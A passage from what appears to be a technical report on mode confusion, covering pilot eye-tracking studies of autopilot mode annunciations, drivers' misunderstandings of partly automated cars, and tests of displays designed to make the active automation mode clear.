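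Other experiments in Sarter's review give higher figures. In an Airbus A340 simulator, Huettig and colleagues (1999) found that the pilots who were flying spent 4.7% of their looking time on the annunciations. Dill and Young (2015) had ten crews fly approaches, some with bad weather, equipment failures or communication errors, and found that at least one pilot was looking at the annunciations for about 12% of the flight. Their figure combines two pilots and covers only approaches, when modes matter a great deal, so it doesn't contradict the lower ones.

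Björklund and colleagues (2006) studied whether pilots look at the mode annunciation after a mode change. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London, and the mode changed 418 times during the flights. Pilots looked within ten seconds in 47% of cases and between ten and twenty seconds in another 13%. In about 40% they never looked. Whether the pilot or the automation had changed the mode made no significant difference.

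The 40% appears to be the average share of changes that an individual pilot didn't check, not the share that neither pilot checked, because the flying pilot checked 56% of the changes and the other pilot 65%, which averages to about 60%. If the two pilots' lapses were unrelated, both would fail to check only about 15% of the changes (0.44 × 0.35). If they tended to overlook the same changes, the figure could be as high as 35%.

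Another experiment suggests that two pilots complement each other less well than one might hope. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 crews on simulated arrivals at London Heathrow. The pilots took turns flying and monitoring, with the autopilot on and off. The table gives the average time in seconds, out of 375, that they spent looking at two displays.

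| Pilot and display | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, attitude display | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Monitoring pilot, attitude display | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Flying pilot, navigation display | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Monitoring pilot, navigation display | 36.4 | 50.5 |

With the autopilot on, the flying pilot looked much less at the attitude display. The monitoring pilot also looked at it less instead of compensating, and both looked more at the navigation display. Jarvis concludes that both pilots in a crew can have the same blind spots. His comparison does not involve mode annunciations, so it can't show how many changes both pilots missed in the experiment by Björklund and colleagues, but it does suggest that the assumption behind the 15% is optimistic.

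Jarvis also objects to how investigators use the phrase "inadequate monitoring". They infer it from the crew having missed something, and assume that adequate monitoring was possible. British guidance tells pilots to monitor the instruments under autopilot as they would when flying by hand, but the pilots in his experiment did not. Nobody has established how often a competent pilot should look at each indication, so we can't tell whether 2.5% is enough.

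### The claim that 30 to 40 percent of changes go undetected

Rosenkrans quotes a 2004 conference paper by Daniel Boorman and Mumaw, on the design of a new autopilot interface, which says that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes even though a green box appears briefly around the new annunciation. In the quoted passage, Boorman and Mumaw attribute the number to "Boeing research" but name no experiment.

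The 747 experiment could be the source of the number, since Boeing took part in it and Mumaw had all the data by early 2000, but nothing in the passage connects the number to the experiment. The experiment by Björklund and colleagues produced a similar number but appeared two years too late to be the source.

Without the underlying experiment, we cannot tell which mode changes the figure covers, how long pilots had to notice them, or whether a change counted as undetected when one pilot missed it or only when both did. If the figure came from eye tracking, "undetected" probably means that pilots did not look at the change. They may have learned about some of these changes from the aircraft's behaviour or from a colleague, and they may have looked at other changes without taking them in. The figure is best treated as an estimate by people who knew the problem well.

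### Why looking is not understanding

Mumaw and Billman distinguish several steps between an indication and the right response. The pilot has to look at the indication, become aware of it, understand it, work out what will happen next, and act. Eye tracking records only whether the pilot looked.

A pilot can look in the right place and still not notice what is there, perhaps because they are thinking about a holiday or listening to a complicated instruction on the radio. People who are concentrating on a task can also miss something in plain view. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, almost half of the viewers who were following one part of the action in a video did not see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Mumaw and Billman think the same thing can happen when a pilot checks that the flaps are set for takeoff, expects them to be set, and does not see that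 they aren't.

Eye tracking can also miss things that pilots notice, because they can see movement at the edge of their vision, such as a fast-changing altitude reading or the other pilot reaching for a control.

Diez and colleagues (2001) had five Boeing 777 pilots fly a desktop simulator and interrupted them six times in each flight to ask what the instruments showed. Sarter reports that the pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position well but did much worse on the annunciations. They could report that some mode was engaged, but not which. They tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they remembered correctly. In the 747 experiment, the average glance at an annunciation was 0.2 seconds shorter than a glance at other instruments, so pilots may often confirm that a label is there without reading it. This is only a plausible guess, because the Diez experiment had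 just five pilots, who were using a simulator of an aircraft they did not normally fly.

Mumaw and Billman therefore want researchers to combine eye tracking with other measures, such as what pilots say, what they can recall and what they know about each mode. They suggest that the best single measure may be whether the pilot does the right thing, because this usually requires all the earlier steps. But a pilot can also act correctly without understanding. The 737 pilot who would have disconnected the autothrottle out of habit would have passed such a test, but might have made a mistake in a situation where that habit was wrong.

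### The SEEV model of attention

SEEV is a model of where people look, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly something catches the eye. Effort is the cost of moving the eyes and head to look at it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that there will be something new to see, and value is how useful that information would be. Jarvis gives one version of the equation, which can be written, with *F* for effort and *E* for expectancy, as

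*P(A) = sS − fF + k(E × V)*

*P(A)* is the probability of attending to an area, *S* is its salience, *V* is its value, and the lowercase letters are weights. Salience, expectancy and value attract attention, and effort discourages it. The result is better read as a score for comparing areas than as a probability, because the formula doesn't keep it between 0 and 1.

An important indicator can score low if the pilot expects no change, because expectancy and value are multiplied. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, that an annunciation has a value of 1 and an expectancy of 0.05, while the altimeter has a value of 0.6 and an expectancy of 0.8. The products are 0.05 and 0.48. Effort makes little difference here because both are on the same display. That leaves only salience to draw the pilot's eyes to the annunciation, and the green box that makes it salient soon disappears.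 This fits Björklund and colleagues' finding that pilots who looked at a change mostly did so within ten seconds.

The vanished glideslope in the 737 experiment is an extreme case. Pilots following a beam did not expect to lose it, and an empty space on the display attracts almost no attention. The empty space was extremely valuable information, but only to a pilot who already suspected that the glideslope was missing.

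How useful a label is also depends on what the pilot knows. A pilot who thinks VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT mean much the same thing may see little point in checking which one is showing. Gaps in knowledge can therefore lead to poor monitoring, and pilots who monitor poorly have fewer chances to correct those gaps.

The model can explain why eight to ten pilots did not look at each false label, but not why nearly all the others looked and failed to react. It is also easy to apply after the fact, since anyone can say that a missed indicator had low expectancy. A proper test would fix the four values before the flight and then compare the predictions with where pilots looked.

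### Watching the aircraft instead of the labels

In these experiments, pilots looked far more at speed, altitude and attitude than at the annunciations. This may be reasonable, because a crash results from what the aircraft does, whatever mode is displayed, and the flight instruments also show failures and disturbances that don't change the mode. The airspeed display, for example, could have warned the crew of Asiana 214. The false labels in the 747 experiment did not affect the flight, so pilots who ignored them and watched the aircraft were no worse off.

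Some experienced pilots deliberately monitor the automation by watching what the aircraft does. In interviews reported by Flight Safety Foundation (2010), pilots said that mode transitions were a frequent source of error and that they became more watchful during them. One described treating the automation "like a bad copilot" and watching everything the aircraft did. If such pilots spent little of their looking time on the annunciations, that measure would understate how carefully they monitor.

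A pilot using this strategy infers the mode from the aircraft's behaviour, so it works only once two modes produce noticeably different behaviour. The difference must also appear early enough for the pilot to work out what is wrong and correct it before harm occurs. The pilot often has minutes to spare when cruising at high altitude, but may have almost no time close to the ground.

Before the descent point, the pilots could have learned only from the annunciation that the aircraft would stay level in VNAV ALT. In cruise, the aircraft flies level in both submodes, so its speed, altitude and pitch look the same. Missing the descent point was a nuisance in the simulator, and a pilot in service could usually recover by starting down late. A similar surprise would be much more serious if a mode failed to level off above a mountain.

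Ordinary disturbances can also hide small differences. Rosenkrans describes a 2007 report from a DC-9 captain whose first officer accidentally knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold while wiping its panel with a damp cloth. The aircraft began to climb slowly, and light turbulence hid the climb until an alarm sounded 250 feet above the assigned altitude. The aircraft strayed about 300 feet in all.

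Later the same year, a 737 was turning to a heading of 325 degrees when it hit another aircraft's wake turbulence. The autopilot's roll mode changed from heading select to control wheel steering, so it no longer turned to the selected heading. The aircraft was still turning the right way, so its behaviour looked normal until it should have levelled its wings. Neither pilot noticed that it had gone past 325 degrees until a controller told them. By the end they were about 70 degrees off course.

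A 1995 simulator experiment, which Rosenkrans also mentions, is the most direct evidence against relying on behaviour alone. Researchers changed the vertical mode without a pilot command, and the display annunciated each change normally. Unlike the false labels on the 747, these changes affected the flight, so pilots could have noticed either the annunciation or the altered path. Eleven of the 12 pilots still deviated significantly from their intended path.

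It makes sense, then, for pilots to spend most of their time looking at the flight instruments, as long as they also read the annunciations when a mode may have changed. In 1998, the trade association for American airlines made a similar recommendation, advising pilots to scan the annunciations deliberately, and not just to confirm their own selections, because many modes change without any action by the pilot. Following this advice means looking for unexpected changes, which the SEEV model predicts pilots will look for least.

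## Studies of drivers in partly automated cars

Airline pilots train for each type of aircraft they fly, but people who buy a partly automated car get at most a short explanation from the dealer, and some don't know which functions their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. They included only models that come with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping assistance, which steers to keep the car in its lane. Yet 17.1% of the owners said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assistance. Owners who were right and confident often mentioned having used the function, getting clear feedback from the car, or hearing about it from the dealer.

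All the cars were supposed to have both functions, so the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake of believing a car has a function it lacks. The researchers also checked the answers against a catalogue of standard equipment rather than the cars themselves, so a few of the owners counted as wrong may have been right.

Drivers who know which functions their car has must still keep track of several similar ones on one small display. Level 2 systems combine adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which steers continuously, and one can stop while the other continues. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, reproduced such a system in a driving simulator. If the road markings disappeared or a bend was too sharp, the lane centring switched off while the cruise control kept working, then switched back on automatically when conditions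 improved. On a straight road, a car can stay in its lane for a while with nobody steering, so the driver may not feel the lane centring stop. Pilots also face indirect mode changes, but in cruising flight they often have minutes to notice one, while a driver may have only seconds.

### Two errors that need different remedies

A driver may believe the automation is on when it is off. This is mode confusion in the strict sense, and it becomes dangerous as soon as the road bends or traffic slows, because nobody is steering or braking.

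A driver may also believe the automation needs no supervision when it does. This mistake can have no consequences for thousands of miles, until the car meets something it can't handle. In a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, the driver may think Level 3 is active when the car is in Level 2, which is again mode confusion. A driver can also know that the car is in Level 2 without knowing that they have to watch the road. This is a gap in mode awareness, and a louder signal wouldn't fix it.

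A system's name can encourage drivers to overestimate what it can do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of Level 2 systems and asked what would be safe to do while using them. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", Tesla's system, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the four other names. Six percent thought they could safely nap with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others. The drivers were told only the systems' names, so the results don't show what Tesla owners believe after months of use.

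### Reading a dashboard that shows a function as inactive

IIHS also tested whether people understand the display of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, which it considered typical of the industry. Eighty volunteers, half of whom had first received a brief introduction to the icons, watched videos filmed from the driver's seat. After each video, the researchers asked whether the adaptive cruise control and lane centring were active and, if not, why not.

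Almost all participants could tell when the cruise control had adjusted the speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most had trouble when the vehicle ahead was still out of range and undetected, whether or not they had received the introduction. Most of those who had not received the introduction also struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. Many of those who had received it could tell, but often couldn't say why the function had stopped.

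Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*, also varied how much the display showed. They report that neither the simple nor the complex layout helped people recognise that the cruise control had not detected a vehicle. People did better when they used the right part of the display to answer, which suggests that some of them were looking at the wrong icons.

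Displays of this kind often signal a problem by removing something, such as the lane lines or the symbol for the vehicle ahead. The pilots who lost the glideslope in the 737 simulator faced the same difficulty. The volunteers knew that questions were coming and didn't have to drive, so a driver in traffic would probably miss more. An owner might learn over time what the icons mean, though.

### Drivers who thought the automation was still on

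To see whether such misunderstandings occur on the road, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed video of 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on English roads and motorways (*Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*). All had used driver assistance before. The researchers explained the controls and the display, told the drivers they were responsible for safety throughout, and put a safety driver in the passenger seat.

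The researchers counted five mode confusions, involving four of the 12 drivers. In each case, the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off. Some had switched it off without noticing by moving the steering wheel slightly, some had not managed to switch it on, and some had misread the display. One driver had switched it off with a small movement of the wheel before testing whether the car would leave the motorway by itself. The driver signalled, asked "will it do it?" and kept both hands hovering near the wheel. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it," without ever finding out that nobody had been steering for a moment.

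The drivers also kept their hands off the wheel for long periods while Autopilot was on. The car displayed a message after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel, and sounded a tone 15 seconds later if the driver didn't react. Eleven of the 12 drivers got the message at least once. It appeared 20 times in total and was followed by the tone seven times. One driver went 77 seconds without touching the wheel and took hold of it only after the safety driver intervened. Banks and colleagues describe this driver as confused about the mode, but Autopilot was on, and the driver may simply have missed the message while watching the road.

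The reported total hands-free time was 21.75 minutes out of roughly eight hours of driving. That is exactly 20 × 60 seconds plus 7 × 15 seconds, so the figure seems to come from the warnings alone. If so, it leaves out every hands-free period shorter than a minute, and the true total was probably higher.

In another road study (Wilson et al., 2020), 21 people drove a Level 2 car on a public highway. Many accidentally switched the automation off because they had trouble with the physical controls, and some of them then believed it was still on. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, report that these drivers realised their mistake only when they expected the car to slow down and it didn't. The car had given both a visual and an audible signal when the automation switched off, but the drivers had noticed neither and had relied on the car's behaviour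 as a proxy indicator of whether the automation was on.

The accidental switch-offs happened early in those drives, so practice probably reduces them, but it may not eliminate the confusion. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley recorded her experiences with a Tesla Model S over six months and reported mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes, despite her expertise in such problems.

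### One car with two levels of automation

Kim and colleagues studied what happens when a car offers both Level 2 and Level 3. Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo XC90 near Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. The researchers simulated both levels. Participants operated Level 2 themselves, but a second driver, hidden in the back seat, drove in Level 3. This method, called a Wizard of Oz study, lets researchers test a function before engineers have built it. Participants had to keep their hands on the wheel in Level 2 but could let go in Level 3.

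| What the researchers saw | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Driver switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Driver took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Driver kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Driver was unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

The last row is the clearest evidence of mode confusion. When Level 3 ended, the car always switched to manual driving, but two of the three drivers had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. One of the three said, "I was not exactly clear on what kind of mode I was in." If the two had acted on their expectation, they would have driven as if the automation were on when it was off. All three cases occurred the first time the car handed back control, so the drivers seem to have learned the rule quickly.

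The drivers who let go of the wheel in Level 2 are much harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues suggest that they may have misunderstood the instructions, wanted to test the system, or thought they were in Level 3. They may also have known they were in Level 2 and let go because of a habit they had picked up in Level 3. In two of the 11 cases the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, which looks more like testing than confusion. The drivers who held the wheel in Level 3 may have mistaken it for Level 2, or they may not have trusted it. One of them reported trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

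Kim and colleagues deliberately use "mode confusion" for all of these problems, including uncertainty about the driver's role. This report defines the term more narrowly, so most of the counts in the table show problems between the driver and the car, but not necessarily mode confusion.

### A display that improved knowledge more than driving

Monsaingeon and colleagues tested whether a richer display helps drivers when the automation drops out. Forty people aged 39 to 65 drove a simulator in three sessions over three weeks. Half had a basic display that showed which functions were on. The others also saw a cloud on the dashboard that grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation approached its limits, with a short message explaining why and what to do. When the automation dropped out, they heard descending notes and felt three jerks in the steering wheel.

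Before the first drive, everyone read a tutorial about the situations in which the automation would stop. The first and last test drives each included 20 events, four of which made the automation stop. The researchers measured how well people controlled the car afterwards, where they looked, and what they knew about the system.

Drivers with the richer display knew more about two of the limits. They scored 6.2 out of 10 on whether the automation could handle any bend, against 4.3 for the others, and 3.8 against 2.0 on whether the cruise control could always brake enough to match the vehicle ahead. Even the better group leaned towards the wrong answer on braking, despite the tutorial. The questionnaire had 12 such questions, and at the usual 5% threshold chance would produce 0.6 significant differences on average, so two are suggestive but not strong evidence.

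Drivers with the richer display knew more about bends and traffic but did not drive better in them. The display improved control of the car only in fog, where its users stayed an average of 0.29 metres from the centre of the lane after the automation dropped out, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. But they knew no more about the fog limit than the others, and had not looked at the dashboard longer beforehand.

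Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that the drivers noticed the coloured cloud in their peripheral vision and reacted without learning anything from it. The notes or the jerks in the wheel could equally explain the result, because the experiment introduced all the signals together. The drivers' trust in the automation also rose more with the richer display, although their driving had hardly improved. A designer who asked only whether people felt more confident would have overestimated the display's benefit.

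### Inferring what a driver believes

All these researchers had to infer what drivers believed from what the drivers did or said. Plum and Shi (2025) argue in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that many studies do this too quickly, treating behaviour that suits the mode as evidence of mode awareness and behaviour that does not as evidence of confusion.

Their example of unsuitable behaviour is a driver in Level 2 who picks up the phone to reply to a spouse's text message. This would look the same to an observer whether the driver thought the car was in a mode that allows it, or knew the car was in Level 2, understood the risk and decided that the message mattered more.

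Suitable behaviour can also give the false impression that a driver knows which mode the car is in. Plum and Shi point out that a driver who is wrong about the mode may do the right thing by coincidence or because the display prompts it. For instance, a driver can follow a message to take hold of the wheel without knowing the mode.

Plum and Shi also say that suitable behaviour is unlikely without mode awareness, because it would happen only by chance. This seems to underestimate habit. One of the 12 drivers in the Tesla study kept their hands on the wheel whether Autopilot was on or off. If Autopilot had switched off without this driver noticing, they would still have been holding the wheel, and nothing would have looked wrong on the video.

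A behaviour is weaker evidence of what a driver believes the more often drivers with the opposite belief do the same thing, as with the ambiguous lamp in the formal analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people are driving in Level 2 with a rule to keep their hands on the wheel. Ten wrongly think they are in Level 3, and eight of those let go. Of the 90 who know the mode, 18 also let go. A researcher who counted everyone who let go as confused would report 26 cases instead of ten, wrongly including 18 drivers who knew the mode and missing the two confused drivers who kept holding the wheel.

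Asking drivers doesn't fully solve the problem. For *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues surveyed people online who drove Level 2 cars. Asked whether they always knew when the car was in partially automated mode, respondents gave an average agreement of 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. This may be mostly true of people who use the system regularly, but the driver who "had a handle on it" would presumably have agreed too. Asking during a drive would catch more false beliefs, but it could also prompt the driver to check the display.

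Plum and Shi therefore recommend combining measures, as Kurpiers and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Kurpiers and colleagues distinguish knowing what a car's modes do from knowing which one is active, and they suggest measuring how people drive, where they look, and how they think the system works. In the texting example, a researcher could check whether the driver had looked at the mode icon before picking up the phone, and later ask which mode was active and what it required. A driver who had looked and answered both questions correctly probably wasn't confused, while one who knew the rules for each level but named the wrong one as active probably was.

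But the measures may disagree. Monsaingeon and colleagues used all three and found better knowledge without better driving in bends, and the reverse in fog. Averaging these results into a single score would hide that difference. Plum and Shi say that mode awareness comes in degrees and that, as far as they know, nobody has established a standard way to measure it in driving. Until someone does, comparing percentages of "confused" drivers across studies requires checking what each researcher counted.

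### Simulators, short drives and long-term observation

In a simulator, researchers can expose every driver to the same failure and let it run its course without hurting anyone. This makes it the best of these settings for comparing displays. It is less useful for estimating how often drivers would miss a failure on a real road. Monsaingeon and colleagues' drivers met an event about every 90 seconds, knew that nothing could hurt them, and may have been bored.

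Short drives on public roads show which errors occur with real cars in real traffic. The five confusions in the Tesla show that attentive people can make this mistake within 40 minutes, even after an introduction. They can't show how common it is among owners, because the drivers were new to the car and the researchers asked them to switch between manual and automated driving more often than they might have chosen to. Someone who could step in also sat in the passenger seat, which may have made some drivers more careful and others bolder.

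Banks and colleagues expect such behaviour to get worse with longer exposure, because people come to trust the automation. But Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which people's use of such systems changed little after the first short exposure. To settle this, researchers have to follow the same drivers for weeks or months. In NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, researchers lent each of 120 drivers one of ten cars fitted with recording equipment for four weeks. Such studies can show how people use the automation on ordinary trips and how their habits change.

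Recordings of drivers usually don't include a statement of which mode the driver believed was active, and habits are ambiguous evidence. In a month-long study of 14 people who had never used partial automation, drivers of a Tesla Model 3 learned to respond faster to its attention reminders and learned when they could do something else between them. The faster responses could be mistaken for growing awareness of the driver's role, when some of these drivers had mainly learned the timing of the alerts. Endsley could report what she believed at each moment, but she was a single, unusually well-informed driver.

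The cars used also limit how far these findings apply to current drivers. The Tesla in Banks and colleagues' study ran version 7 of Autopilot, IIHS tested the display of a 2017 Mercedes, and in the Gothenburg study a person in the back seat acted as the Level 3 system. Manufacturers have since changed their displays and alerts, and some change them by software update after the sale, so an owner's correct knowledge can become outdated. The 2026 survey covers newer cars, but its questions to owners were only about which functions their car had. An owner who answers correctly may still not know whether the car is steering at a given moment.

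## Tests of displays designed to make the mode clear

People can miss a mode change or misunderstand a mode. These errors need different remedies, so designers have tried to make mode changes more noticeable, show what a mode does as well as its name, and remove modes that people confuse. The experiments on these remedies are hard to compare because some measured whether people noticed a change, others measured whether they understood it or acted correctly, and many measured only whether they liked the display.

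### Making a change harder to miss

Most mode indicators work only if the operator looks at them. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 publications and found that designers most often used words on a display, and icons second most often. Some added sounds, lights, vibrations in the seat or steering wheel, or scents.

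In 1999, Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested whether vibration helps pilots notice mode changes they had not commanded. Pilots in a flight simulator received visual cues, vibrations, or both while also doing other visual tasks. They detected more changes and responded faster when they felt a vibration, and their performance on the other tasks did not suffer. Mark Nikolic and Sarter got similar results in 2001 with visual signals designed for peripheral vision. In the SEEV model, both kinds of signal increase salience, so they can work even when the pilot expects no change.

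These experiments measured whether participants noticed a mode change, not whether they understood what it meant. A vibration might not have helped the nine pilots in the 747 experiment who looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and they might have paid less attention to the vibration after feeling it on every flight for a year.

Rosenkrans quotes a Boeing estimate that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes despite the green box that highlights the label. If the estimate is right, highlighting the label itself may be less effective.

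### Showing what the aircraft will do

The cognitive scientist Hutchins, who designed an alternative display, pointed out that all the mode displays then in use showed autopilot modes as text. Pilots have to work out from these labels what the autopilot will do, which can be difficult. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports that 289 rules govern the changes between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them. Many of the mode labels also looked alike, although the modes could produce very different flight paths.

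Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tested a display that described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming the control mode. Airline pilots flew a complete flight in a simulator. One group had no special preparation, another was trained on the rules behind vertical guidance, and a third had both the training and the new display. Training improved performance, and adding the display improved it further. Because the experiment measured how pilots flew, it is better evidence of a practical benefit than a survey of opinions. But nobody used the display without the training, so the experiment can't show whether it would help pilots who don't know the rules.

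A less drastic change is to mark what the automation is controlling. To tell whether the automation is controlling a Boeing 777's airspeed, a pilot has to read the autothrottle label and know that the autothrottle can be engaged without controlling speed, as it was on Asiana 214. The pilot may then have to read the pitch mode and check that the autopilot is on.

In an experiment published in 2018, researchers drew a green border around each flight value that the automation controlled. Twelve pilots and eight aerospace engineers watched five simulated situations with the old and new displays. With the borders, they looked at each point for less time and reported a lower workload. However, they only had to call out label changes, not explain them, so the results don't show that they understood the modes better.

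Other designers have replaced the words with pictures. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a survey in which pilots clearly preferred pictograms of the autopilot's modes to text. The pilots judged still images while not flying and under no time pressure, so their preference is weak evidence of how well they would use the pictograms in flight.

### Predicting the path

A display can also show what the automation is about to do. In *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues tested a NASA display that adds a green line to the pilots' map and to a side view of the flight. The line shows where the aircraft will go over the next five minutes if nobody changes the settings. Green circles on the line show where the mode will change and what the new mode will be.

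The experiment included a descent in which the usual display was misleading. The plan was to descend at about 290 knots and slow to 250 just before a point that the aircraft had to cross at 11,000 feet, but a controller told the crew to slow down early. A jet has difficulty slowing and descending at the same time, so the aircraft flattened its descent and ended up above the planned path. A line extending its current direction made it look as if it would arrive too high. But with its engines idling, the aircraft descends more steeply at 250 knots than at 290, so it would be back on the planned path by the crossing point, as the green line showed in advance.

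Ten crews from three airlines flew the simulator, which had displays like those of a Boeing 787. All the pilots extended the speed brakes to get back to the planned path when they flew without the prediction, but with it they could see that this was unnecessary. Etherington and colleagues estimate that not extending the brakes saved 500 pounds of fuel. The pilots liked the display, rating its acceptability at just over 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

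The result with the speed brakes is more useful, because it concerns what pilots did. But the pilots had watched a video of the same arrival with the same speed instruction and then practised it, so they may partly have remembered what to do. Many also forgot about the display when their workload rose and went back to using the speed brakes. The experiment didn't test whether the display prevents mode confusion, because a pilot could know which mode was active and still misjudge where the aircraft would be in three minutes.

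### The interpreter display

Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposes an "interpreter" display that airlines could add to existing cockpits. It would use simple graphics to show what the automation is doing now and what it will do next, two of the questions Wiener heard pilots ask. The current mode labels and controls would stay where they are.

Mumaw also helped test a display called "Automation Does What?", which follows the same approach. It shows only the automation's behaviour, and the modes stay on another screen. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations*, had pilots use it in a NASA simulator and compared it with a flight deck modelled on the 787. They based the comparison on guided discussion and pilots' comments, although they also recorded eye movements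 and data from the simulated aircraft.

Discussing a display with pilots can show whether they find it sensible and which symbols puzzle them. To test whether the interpreter display prevents mode confusion, researchers could repeat the VNAV ALT part of the 747 experiment, in which the aircraft would fly past its descent point unless the pilot intervened. They could give the display to half the pilots and count how many in each group intervened in time.

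The NASA path prediction assumes that the pilots will leave the flaps, landing gear and automation settings as they are. It updates when they change something, but it cannot account for a controller's next instruction, so it can be wrong even if pilots understand the display perfectly. Pilots would have to remember that the prediction depends on the current settings.

### Removing modes

Engineers can simplify a confusing system instead of explaining it. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) compared this approach with adding labels.

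They started from a conventional adaptive cruise control. Switching it on puts it in the armed state, and it doesn't control the speed until the driver presses "set". Braking puts it in the cancelled state, from which the driver can restart it with "resume". Pressing the accelerator overrides it only until the driver releases the pedal.

Eom and Lee's test of an interface resembles the composite models in the formal analysis. If two states look the same to the driver, the same action must lead to the same displayed mode from either one. A conventional four-mode interface fails this test because it displays "active" both when the system is controlling the speed and when the driver is overriding it. Eom and Lee fixed this in two ways:

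- The five-mode interface leaves the car unchanged and gives the overridden state its own label.
- The three-mode interface changes how the car works. The system starts controlling the speed as soon as the driver switches it on, and pressing the accelerator cancels it, just as braking does. The only modes left are off, cancelled and active.

Forty drivers with little experience of cruise control each used all three interfaces in a simulator that did the steering. Each drive included ten events, such as another car cutting in. After each event, the experimenter paused the simulation, covered the display and asked which mode the system was in, then uncovered the display and asked again. This produced 400 answers per interface with the display covered and 400 with it visible. The last row of the table counts the errors in which a driver thought the system was active when it was off, armed or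 cancelled.

| Wrong answers | Three modes | Four modes | Five modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, before looking | 18 | 66 | 66 |
| All errors, after looking | 4 | 33 | 40 |
| Wrongly thought it was active, before / after looking | 13 / 4 | 12 / 1 | 18 / 4 |

The five-mode interface passed the formal test but did no better than the conventional one. Eom and Lee explain that the conflict it removed had caused few errors.

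With the four-mode interface, looking at the display made drivers more likely to mistake "armed" for "cancelled". They did so in 14% of cases before looking and 23% after. Eom and Lee blame the labels' similar colours, orange and red, and drivers' poor understanding of how the two modes differ.

The three-mode interface greatly reduced total errors, and all 40 drivers preferred it. Part of the reduction was inevitable because a system with no armed mode gives drivers no chance to confuse "armed" with "cancelled". That confusion accounted for 24 of the 33 errors that remained with four modes after drivers had looked. It can still matter, because a driver who presses "resume" in the armed state gets no response and may think the system has started.

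The three-mode interface did not reduce the most dangerous error, thinking that the system is controlling the speed when it isn't. Before looking, drivers made this error 13 times with three modes and 12 times with four. The three-mode interface did reduce the opposite error, thinking that an active system is inactive, which Degani made on the exit ramp. Before looking, drivers made that error four times with three modes and 27 times with four.

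Reducing the number of labels without simplifying the car itself can lead to more errors. In an earlier experiment by Lee's group, drivers made fewer errors with the five-mode interface than with an older three-mode interface that used the same "standby" label for the armed and cancelled states. The later three-mode interface worked better because the car no longer had an armed state.

A drawback of the simpler three-mode system is that a driver who speeds up to overtake has to press "resume" afterwards, whereas a conventional system would take over again automatically. A driver who forgets may wrongly expect the car to slow down for the vehicle ahead. The experiment measured whether drivers could name the mode when asked, so it can't show how often drivers would make this mistake in traffic.

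Removing a mode or a difference between modes isn't always best. Eom and Lee summarise a study in which Furukawa and colleagues tested a cruise control with separate modes for low and high speeds. Drivers were more aware of the mode when the two speed ranges overlapped, contrary to what many designers would expect.

### Clutter, nuisance alerts and confirmations

Each added signal leaves the operator less attention for the others. In the test of the NASA path prediction, most pilots did not find the displays cluttered, but one complained that the map was, and pilots wanted its text removed. Another pilot saw "no reason for both ALT CAP and ALT HOLD", the labels for capturing an altitude and holding it. The MD-88 incident that Rushby analysed depended on the difference between these two modes, so a label that seems unnecessary on nearly every flight can still be important on a rare one.

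Alerts can also become a nuisance. An alert for every mode change would have sounded 418 times during the flights that Björklund and colleagues studied, probably mostly for changes the crew had requested or expected. Pilots would soon learn that the alert rarely meant trouble. An alert for unexpected changes would be more informative, but the automation has no information about what the crew expects. An alert for every mode change made without a command would still sound at each routine levelling off.

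Requiring pilots to confirm each mode change would ensure a response, but they might press the button just to clear the message. If doing so became a habit, the confirmation would be a poor indicator of whether they were aware of the change.

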